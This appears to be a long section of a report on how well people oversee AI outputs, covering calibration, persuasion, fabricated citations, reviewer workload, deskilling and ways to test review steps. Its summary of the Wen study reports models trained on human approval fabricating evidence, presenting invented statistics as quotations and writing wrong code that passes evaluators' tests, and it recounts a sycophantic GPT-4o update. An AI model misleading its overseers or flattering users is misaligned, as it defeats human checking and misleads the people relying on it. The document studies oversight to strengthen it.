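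Made-up numbers make it easier to see the drawback of expressing doubt indiscriminately. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a phrase of doubt makes reviewers reject 15% more of the wrong answers it accompanies and 3% more of the right ones.

| Where the phrase appears | Extra errors caught | Extra right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On all 100 answers | 1.5 | 2.7 |
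| On the 25 least certain answers, 8 of them wrong | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A notice on every page that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the reviewer choose what to check, and may make her more suspicious of everything. In experiments that Naito cites, labelling content as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy whether or not it was true.

Even a targeted warning depends on calibration. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was poorly calibrated at first, and they had to adjust its confidence scores using a separate set of examples. An office would similarly need to count how often answers with a phrase like "fairly sure" are right before relying on that phrase.

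### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't always tell whether an answer is correct, this training rewards answers that look correct, even if they're wrong.

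*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the people who check the answers. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the change.

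| Task and what training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Catch rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading questions, predicted judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Training hardly improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The evaluators weren't putting in less effort, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540).

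The trained models were better at the things evaluators checked. On the reading questions, the original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model argued consistently, picked out convenient fragments of the passage and invented more believable evidence. In one case it made up statistics and presented them as quotations, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on those tests.

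The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters. Most people can't read several thousand words carefully in three minutes, so an officer with more time might be harder to mislead. Wen and colleagues didn't test reviewers of different ability. For the programs, they used passing two simple tests as a substitute for human approval, because there weren't enough human judgments to train on. They also trained models on true correctness, and these misled people much less often. So the problem comes from rewarding apparent correctness, and a developer can reduce it wherever a program can check the answer.

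Later work has mostly extended the theory and added a prominent example. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses Wen's figures, including a 9.4-point rise in human approval alongside a 1.8-point fall in correctness, to illustrate a theory of how flawed rewards can abruptly change a model's behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, so that it told users what they wanted to hear. The updated model encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when preference data makes a model more sycophantic.

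Sycophancy is a particular problem when the human judges first. If the officer types "looks like about ten hours" before the system drafts its recommendation, a sycophantic model may recommend ten hours, and she may mistake this for independent agreement. She should therefore form her first judgment before seeing the model's answer and keep it hidden from the model.

### Persuasion by volume

More recent models can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change the views of members of the public on British policy questions. They ran 18,978 conversations across all their experiments. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In another experiment, on giving to Save the Children, AI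 raised donations by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to about the length and pace of a debater's, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters they had coached. The AI used fewer hedging phrases than people, but also fewer words of strong conviction, and adjusting for both didn't reduce its advantage. Asking a system to sound less confident may therefore do little to reduce this advantage if it still produces a long list of reasons.

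Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

Persuading survey participants or donors differs from persuading a trained reviewer. The participants were chatting about political opinions or a small donation, and nobody had asked them to check claims against a file. A benefits officer has the documents, knows the rules and may have to defend her decision. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people who wouldn't choose to take part in such conversations. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effects on political opinion had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points. That decline is less reassuring for review, because the officer may act on the AI's argument within minutes.

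The result about quantity still matters to the reviewer because the number of claims affects how much she can verify. Checking 37 claims would take her more than nine minutes, even with the source beside each claim and only 15 seconds per check. A shorter justification could be easier to review even if it contained the same proportion of mistakes.

### Fabricated references that passed peer review

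Academic publishing provides evidence from real reviewers. A language model asked for references may invent a paper, with authors, a journal and page numbers. Researchers can check whether each published reference matches a real work and count the invented ones that got past reviewers.

Naito's figure of about one in twenty papers at two 2025 conferences comes from Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem's *Phantom References* (2026). They used software to compare the references in accepted papers with several databases, then searched the web for those it couldn't match. They counted references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but not errors in the year or venue.

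GPTZero, which sells a reference checker, got a lower figure for one of the same conferences, NeurIPS (machine learning). Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, though the post also gives the number of papers as 51. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reuses that list, so it isn't a separate count, but it adds that people at GPTZero checked every reference the software flagged. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, also checked references by hand, for three language processing conferences.

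| Count | 2025 papers covered | What counted | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | At least two likely fabricated references | About 5% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS | At least one confirmed fabrication | About 1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | At least one confirmed fabrication | 2.6% |

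The higher figure for NeurIPS is about five times the lower one, even though it required two fabrications per paper. Some of Russinovich's likely cases may be false alarms, and GPTZero's list gives only a minimum. The increase over time is clearer. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports a similar rise in biomedical journals, though from a much lower level. About one paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025.

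These counts don't show what share of fabricated references reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many reviewers noticed and removed before publication. AI may not have caused every case either. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy faulty entries from reference managers or Google Scholar.

The reviewers probably missed most of these references because they never looked them up. The median paper in Sakai's sample had 39 references, so spending even one minute checking each would have taken 39 minutes. Without checking, a reviewer would be unlikely to recognise a fabrication unless she knew that literature very well. Some fabrications were unconvincing, such as a reference on GPTZero's list that named its first author as "Firstname Lastname".

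The authors were supposed to check their references first, and many apparently didn't. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey with 94 valid responses in which 41.5% of researchers copied reference entries without checking them, and 44.4% took no action when they came across a suspicious one. Each person may also have assumed that someone else would check, as members of the pairs in the flight simulator could have done.

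Software can do much of the work of checking references cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper, and ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions, according to Fortune (2026). But a person still has to examine what the software flags, because in Sakai's sample only about 5% of papers with a single suspicious reference contained a fabrication, compared with 77% of those with four or more. General-purpose models can be worse. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 caught many fabrications but also flagged nearly half of the genuine references, which would mean almost 20 false alarms in a typical paper. Even a reference that exists may not support the sentence it follows.

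### What to put in front of the reviewer

The most direct improvement is to show the source beside each claim. In Mr Hale's case, the sentence about washing and dressing would appear next to the nurse's note, and the officer could see that the note doesn't establish it. Ordinary software should retrieve the passage from the file, because a model can invent citations too. Several of the fabricated references on GPTZero's list had identifiers that led to a different paper. Software can also check that every quotation appears word for word in the file. This would have exposed the invented statistics in Wen's experiment, but not the convenient fragments, which were real.

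To help the officer notice omissions, the screen could list the documents that no claim relies on. The daughter's letter would be on that list, and its date and subject might prompt the officer to open it. The list could be long for a 60-page file, so the office might put recent letters and anything from a doctor at the top.

Marking differences helps when the reviewer has seen most of the text before. If only three figures in a renewal letter have changed since last year, the clerk can check those three carefully without rereading everything. But a mistake carried over from last year's letter will be unmarked, and people tend to miss what the software doesn't flag. The software should also compare the letter with current records, such as this year's rent table, and mark anything that conflicts.

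People who give final approval need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are approving. The AI's summary, its explanation and a note that the officer agreed could all come from the same misreading of the nurse's note, even though they may seem to give a manager three reasons to sign. She should at least be able to open the original documents, and for some cases she could read them before seeing the summary. If an AI agent reports that it checked the current rent table, she should be able to see in the case system's own log which table the agent opened.

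## What happens as volume grows, errors become rare and skills fade

Opening original documents and reading an agent's logs take time, and a reviewer has less time for each item as the number of items grows. Suppose a benefits clerk spends six hours a day reviewing letters. She has a little over seven minutes for each letter if she gets 50 a day, but only about 43 seconds if she gets 500.

The time she has to check each letter falls even faster, because some of the work on each letter takes the same time however many she gets. If she needs 20 seconds to open a letter and the claimant's file, she has 412 seconds left to check each letter when she gets 50 a day, but only 23 seconds when she gets 500. With ten times as many letters, she has about an eighteenth of the checking time for each, and she spends almost three hours a day opening letters and files.

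She could also check 72 letters properly, at five minutes each, and approve the other 428 unread. Her manager would see 500 approvals either way.

Naito cites evidence that time matters even for skilled reviewers. When a promotion reduces the hours a patent examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An examiner who has just earned a promotion is presumably no less able than before, so the shorter time is a more likely cause than a lack of skill.

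Offices also tend to send more work through a model once it becomes more accurate. The clerk then sees more letters, and a smaller share of them contain errors. When this share (the error prevalence) falls, she may catch a smaller proportion of the errors, even if she is as capable and careful as before.

### Why rare errors are easy to approve

In signal detection theory, a reviewer's catch rate depends on two separate things. One is how well she can tell wrong letters from correct ones, which psychologists call discrimination and measure as d′ ("d-prime"). The other is her threshold, which is how suspicious a letter has to look before she objects.

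Suppose the clerk could score how suspicious each letter seems to her. Correct letters average 0 and wrong letters average d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. If d′ is 2, most wrong letters seem more suspicious than most correct ones, but the two groups overlap. She objects to every letter that scores above her threshold.

An ideal observer sets the threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes. If p is the error prevalence, that threshold is

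d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false objection / cost of a miss)]

With d′ at 2 and equal costs for both mistakes, the theory gives these results.

| Error prevalence | Best threshold | Catch rate | Correct letters objected to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The clerk's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. When 2% of letters are wrong, correct letters outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a letter that looks moderately suspicious is probably correct. Even a letter as suspicious as the average wrong letter has only about a 13% chance of being wrong. If wrongly approving a letter is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, she is right to approve it.

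A miss and a false objection usually don't do equal harm. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false objection, the two ratios in the formula cancel out, and the best threshold goes back to 1. She then catches 84% of the errors again. In 1,000 letters with 20 errors, she catches about 17 instead of three, but she also objects to about 155 correct letters instead of two.

That is reasonable only if objecting to a correct letter does little harm. If she rewrites each letter she objects to, she may spoil many of those 155. If a colleague instead spends ten minutes rechecking each one, the lower threshold would take about two hours of the colleague's time for each additional error caught. That would be worthwhile for wrongful refusals but not for misspelt names.

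The clerk may also have more to lose from a needless objection than from a missed error. If her supervisor ranks clerks by letters cleared, the objection lowers her ranking, while the error harms a claimant she will probably never meet. She could therefore have a very high threshold for objecting without being careless or trusting the AI too much.

Less time can also reduce d′, because she has less chance to notice what distinguishes a wrong letter. The effect is much greater when errors are rare. The table below shows an ideal observer's catch rate when misses and false alarms are equally bad.

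| | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d′ = 1 | 69% | 0.03% |
| d′ = 2 | 84% | 17% |
| d′ = 3 | 93% | 58% |

In the top right cell, the clerk approves nearly everything because her impressions are too weak to outweigh the 98% chance that the letter is fine. Telling her to be more suspicious would make her catch more errors, but she would also object to many correct letters. Putting this year's rent table beside the letter could raise d′ and so help her catch more errors without adding false objections.

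An error she can look up may have a d′ far above 3. At d′ = 5, she would catch 96% of errors even at 2% prevalence. But that only helps if she opens the table, and complacency may lead her to stop after weeks of finding the figures correct. According to research Naito cites, people miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. So the percentages above illustrate the problem rather than predict results at any particular office.

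*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. It gives examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect sensitivity, which d′ measures, or response bias, which depends on the threshold. The distinction helps with choosing a remedy. A clerk who can't see the mistake needs better information or more time, while one who sees something odd but accepts the output anyway may need a different incentive.

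Unfairness is particularly hard to handle in a review of single items. If a hiring system slightly underrates older applicants, each rejection may look reasonable by itself, so the reviewer's d′ could be close to zero however long she looks. Finding the pattern would take systemic oversight of many decisions. People may also disagree about what counts as unfair, in which case there is no agreed answer to measure her judgments against.

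Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as signal detection, and warn that people can miss relevant cues when the interface is poor or they see the information too briefly. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* provides some experimental support for the point about interfaces. It reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. Both what they learned before the task and how the information appeared during it significantly affected how well they detected errors.

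When volume grows and errors become rare, a review can look better as it gets worse. Suppose an office replaces a model that gets 10% of letters wrong with one that gets 2% wrong, and increases the clerk's load from 50 letters a day to 500. The figures below assume that she remains an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, which is generous because she has a tenth of the time for each letter.

| Per day | 50 letters, 10% wrong | 500 letters, 2% wrong |
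| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drafts | 5 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Errors missed | 2.7 | 8.3 |

The share of letters that go out with a missed error falls from 5.4% to 1.7%, so each claimant is safer, but the number of people who receive such a letter triples. Naito points out that institutions observe and respond to the errors they detect, and in this example detected errors go down. A manager who looked only at the log of corrections would conclude that the problem was shrinking.

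### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company through this kind of growth in volume. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before the author merges it into the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

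| | Before the increase | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because it also had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of reading grew more than the number of pull requests did.

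For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had 310. Based on the percentages above, the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a human-written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more substantive review in total, but that review grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention and to have handled the extra work by simply approving it. But an approval without comment isn't always careless, because a reviewer may read a good change thoroughly and have nothing to say.

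AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that did find more rounds, with 11.8% more on AI-generated code. It also cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. These findings are compatible if reviewers skip many AI-generated pull requests and work harder on the ones they read.

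He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. A defender of the company could reasonably say that it got twice the output and that the lighter human review did no visible harm.

But a flat revert rate doesn't show whether reviewers still catch errors. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious defect and reviewers catch half of them, so 2% get through. If AI reduces the share of defective changes to 2.5%, reviewers could catch only a fifth of them and 2% would still get through. The company's revert rate would be the same, even though its reviewers had become much worse at finding defects.

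Reverts also depend on someone noticing the defect and choosing to undo the change instead of repairing it. Some damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, may not prompt a revert for years. The revert rate can also fall because volume grows. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so the rate fell. Bug fixes rose faster, 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data to tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

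The merge rate is even less informative, because it depends on the review itself. A reviewer who approves everything produces a very high merge rate. The study covers one enthusiastic company that set no limit on AI tool spending, and the developers weren't randomly assigned to use the tools, so other firms may get quite different results. It is still much better evidence about workload than a laboratory task, because the reviewers were doing their real jobs for more than two years.

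*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a multinational company who had a high review load. They said the pressure could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have given up human review on purpose. StrongDM, a software company, tells its coding agents that people must not review their code.

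### When reviewers hand the review to AI

A reviewer with too much to read can also have a model write her review. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. At ICLR 2025, an AI critic had commented on reviews that people submitted. If a model writes the review, the conference loses the human judgment that the critic was supposed to improve.

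The 21% figure is only as reliable as the method for telling AI-written reviews from human ones. Suppose a program recognises 95% of AI-written reviews and flags 21% of all reviews. The true share of AI-written reviews is about 21% if the program wrongly flags 1% of human reviews, but about 13% if it wrongly flags 10% of them. Human readers wouldn't be able to reliably check the program's results, since the research Naito cites found that people are only modestly accurate at recognising AI text.

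Overwork may be only part of the cause. Some reviewers may use a model because they have too many papers, and others because it is easier. A limit on the number of papers would help the first group but might not change the second group's behavior.

The danger is that an editor will count such a review as an independent human opinion. If two of a paper's three reviewers submitted the same model's answer, they may well have missed the same mistakes, and the editor has no easy way to know.

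### Detection rates before and after AI in colonoscopy

Time and incentives can't help a reviewer who has lost the skill to recognise an error. Bainbridge argued that people who stop doing a job lose practice at it, and a 2025 study of colonoscopy seemed to provide evidence from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

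Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the software was switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months or so before the introduction with those from AI-off days in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

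| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is large, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before the system arrived, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. AI appears to have helped only when the last two rows are compared on their own. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, if doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it.

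The result doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. The researchers used existing records, so they couldn't randomly assign doctors to work before or after AI was introduced. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the detection rate doesn't measure how often doctors found them when they were present. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would fall even if doctors missed no more than before. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture.

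Another explanation comes from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, and tired or hurried doctors might find less, which would fit the other evidence on workload. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and most of the increase came after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been doing diagnostic colonoscopies in place of screening ones, so their total workload did not necessarily rise as much. The suspension may matter more because it changed who was having a colonoscopy.

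Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the software to mark something. The difference doesn't matter to a patient examined on a day without the AI, but a habit is probably quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Faster withdrawal could explain the lower rate. Zhou also notes that the detection rates were low compared with the 35% target for American doctors, which makes it harder to apply the result elsewhere. The average numbers of adenomas and advanced adenomas per examination didn't change significantly, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest change in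 either.

In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. Sánchez, whose review also covered other parts of medicine, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a somewhat different measure from the Polish study's.

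| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so the trial's small size alone doesn't explain the result. The less experienced group's apparent improvement almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist did each examination, because three endoscopists with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase.

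Both studies can still be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work, while the doctors in their own study had stopped using AI altogether. A doctor who expects the software's help most days may look less actively on the days without it, then recover once she knows it isn't coming back. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so this explanation comes from someone who knows the Polish data well.

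A less encouraging explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors made little use of the AI. It didn't improve their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest they may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to lose any skill, and their result is weak evidence about reviewers who do depend on their system. The trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout, so improvement over time could have cancelled out any skill the doctors lost by using AI.

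### Caps, rotation and unaided practice

The most direct response to excessive volume is to cap it. An office first has to decide how long a proper check takes, then limit the number of items to what its reviewers can handle. With six hours of reviewer time and five minutes per letter, the cap is 72 letters. Naito writes the general condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each needs and C is the reviewers' available time.

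Whether an organisation can enforce a cap depends on where the work comes from. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If examiners had to clear them all in the usual time, they could give each application little more than a third of the normal attention. The preprint server arXiv has responded to rising submissions by limiting each person to two a month. A benefits office can't limit claims, but it can stop its model from drafting more letters than the clerks can check, or hire more clerks. Otherwise the letters above the cap have to wait, which also harms claimants.

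Combining a cap with triage can give the clerk more time and raise the prevalence of errors in her queue. Suppose software chooses 72 letters from 500 and includes seven of the ten wrong ones. Prevalence in her queue rises from 2% to almost 10%. With a d′ of 2, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal observer would catch about three of the seven, compared with fewer than two of the ten in the full queue. If the extra time raised her d′ to 3, she would catch more than five. She would miss the other three wrong letters because nobody would read them.

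He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer read. Deciding in advance seems much better than leaving tired reviewers to make the same decision case by case. The company in their study had a public target for output, and its count of merged pull requests did not show that human review was declining.

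Rotation means moving reviewers between tasks before their attention fades. A clerk might review letters for an hour, answer claimants' questions for an hour, and then work out some awards from scratch. This addresses fatigue and boredom, but errors remain just as rare and she gets no more time per letter. She can end up with less if the same number of letters has to fit into fewer hours of review. None of the studies of coding or colonoscopy tested rotation, so the case for it depends mainly on older research about vigilance. Faas and colleagues include variety of skills among the features of good oversight work, but that is a principle of job design, not evidence that reviewers catch more errors.

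Unaided practice is a more specific remedy for fading skills. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. They argue that some change in skill is acceptable, because doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider the change unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* also includes requirements for maintaining competence.

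The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that switching the AI off is enough to preserve skills. Its endoscopists did almost half of their later examinations without AI, far more than most offices would schedule, and their detection rate on those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, ordinary work without it didn't prevent the fall. Practice might work better if doctors trained a specific skill and found out afterwards what they had missed, but the studies so far haven't tested this.

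Unaided work also does harm when the AI is good. A less experienced doctor who finds polyps in 39.5% of patients when using AI and 31.9% without it will probably miss some on an AI-off day that they would have found with AI. Practising on simulated cases avoids that harm. In a benefits office, clerks could practise on old claims whose correct awards are known, so that no claimant risks a slower or worse decision.

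Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI. Suppose a clerk's decisions stay 95% accurate with the model's help for two years, while her accuracy without it falls from 90% to 75%. An office that measured only her accuracy with the model wouldn't notice the decline until the model went offline or started making a new kind of mistake, when it would need the skill she had lost.

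## How to test whether a review step works

An office's review policy and approval log, probably the first places it would look, don't show whether its clerks still catch errors. A clerk can review every letter, as the policy requires, and have her name in the log 500 times a day even if she has stopped finding mistakes.

A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations tend to call "control". The right-hand column applies them to the benefits office.

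| | What it is | In the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated control | What the policy or contract says should happen | "A clerk reviews every letter before it goes out" |
| Operating control | The mechanism that makes it happen | The software holds each letter until a clerk approves it, and she has the file, enough time and the authority to reject it |
| Evidence of operation | The record that the mechanism operated | A log of which documents she opened, for how long, and what she changed |

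The commentary suggests checking a control for eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. This can expose some failures before anyone runs an experiment. For example, if a policy requires extra review of "high-risk" claims but nobody has decided which claims those are, nothing triggers the review.

Cigna had a stated control and a doctor's signature on every denial, but the doctors could sign without opening a file, so the signatures were not evidence that a doctor had reviewed the case.

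To find out whether a clerk's review works, the office has to compare her decisions with the right answers. Better records aren't enough, because a log can show that she had the rent table open for five minutes, but she may still have approved the wrong figure.

### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations count overrides instead, as NIST suggests they should. In the earlier ten-letter example, Clerk A and Clerk B had the same override rate despite very different results. This can also happen when errors are rare. Suppose teams in Leeds and York each review 10,000 letters, and the model gets 2% of them wrong. The Leeds team catches 60% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct letters, while the York team catches 10% and spoils 2.02%. Both teams override about 218 letters.

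| | Leeds | York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drafts corrected, out of 200 | 120 | 20 |
| Correct drafts spoiled, out of 9,800 | 98 | 198 |
| Override rate | 2.18% | 2.18% |
| Final error rate | 1.78% | 3.78% |

The Leeds team slightly improves on the model, while the York team almost doubles its error rate.

With e for the model's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate, the override rate is

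ec + (1 − e)f

If the override rate falls, the office can't tell why from that number alone. The model may have improved, the clerks may have stopped checking its output, or they may have stopped making needless changes.

The overrides are still worth checking. If a senior colleague goes through all 218 overrides from each team, she will find that 55% of the Leeds changes were corrections, compared with 9% in York. But this check will miss the 80 wrong letters that Leeds approved and the 180 that York approved.

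### Seeding known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the office places among real work to see whether reviewers catch it. A test could run like this:

1. List the kinds of error that matter, in roughly the proportions in which the model makes them.
2. Put those errors into drafts based on old claims whose correct awards the office has already settled.
3. Mix the drafts into the clerks' normal queue at random. Tell the clerks that seeded errors exist, but not where they are.
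4. Record whether the clerk corrected the seeded error itself. Fixing a misspelt name in the same letter doesn't count.
5. Stop every seeded letter from going out, whatever the clerk decides.

Suppose the clerks catch 120 of 200 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 0.035. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 53% to 67%. With only 50 seeded errors, it would run from 46% to 74%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many seeded errors. The calculation treats every seeded error as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if the clerks differ a lot from each other.

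The office also needs the false override rate, which seeded errors can't measure. To estimate it, the office could mix in 1,000 letters it knows are correct. If the clerks spoil ten, the estimate is 1%, but the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a catch rate of 60%, the model's break-even error rate could be from 0.8% to 2.9%. An office whose model is wrong 2% of the time still wouldn't know whether its review reduces errors.

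Checking the overrides gives a much better estimate for less work, because they include every correct draft that a clerk spoils. In Leeds, 218 checks would find 98 spoiled drafts out of about 9,800 correct ones, which narrows the interval to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

Seeded errors can also test whether anyone notices that the whole system has failed. The office could put the same outdated rent figure into 30 letters across several clerks' queues and measure how long it takes somebody to report the pattern. Clerks might correct most of the letters without reporting it, much as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment rejected wrong answers without concluding that the AI had broken down.

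### Blind second review

Seeded errors are artificial, so an office should also look for real ones. In a blind second review, another clerk takes a random sample of cases with finished letters and works out the answer to each from the original documents. She doesn't see the model's draft or the first clerk's decision, since either could lead her to the same mistake. Someone compares her answers with the letters only after she has finished.

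In Leeds, the clerks left 9,782 letters unchanged, 80 of them wrong. If a second clerk reviews 2,000 of these, she should find about 16 errors, which implies roughly 80 in all. Since the team corrected 120 errors, the estimated catch rate is again about 60%, but with a wider interval of roughly 49% to 73%. At five minutes a letter, the second review takes 167 hours, while reviewing 200 seeded letters takes about 17. Seeding therefore gives a more precise estimate for less work, but second review measures the errors that actually reach claimants. An office could reasonably run seeds all year and a second review every few months.

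If the second clerk wrongly disputes 1% of the correct letters, she will raise about 20 false alarms alongside the 16 real errors, so a third person has to settle each disagreement from the file. Errors that both clerks miss never appear as disagreements, so the true catch rate is probably somewhat lower than the estimate.

### Comparing people, AI and workflows

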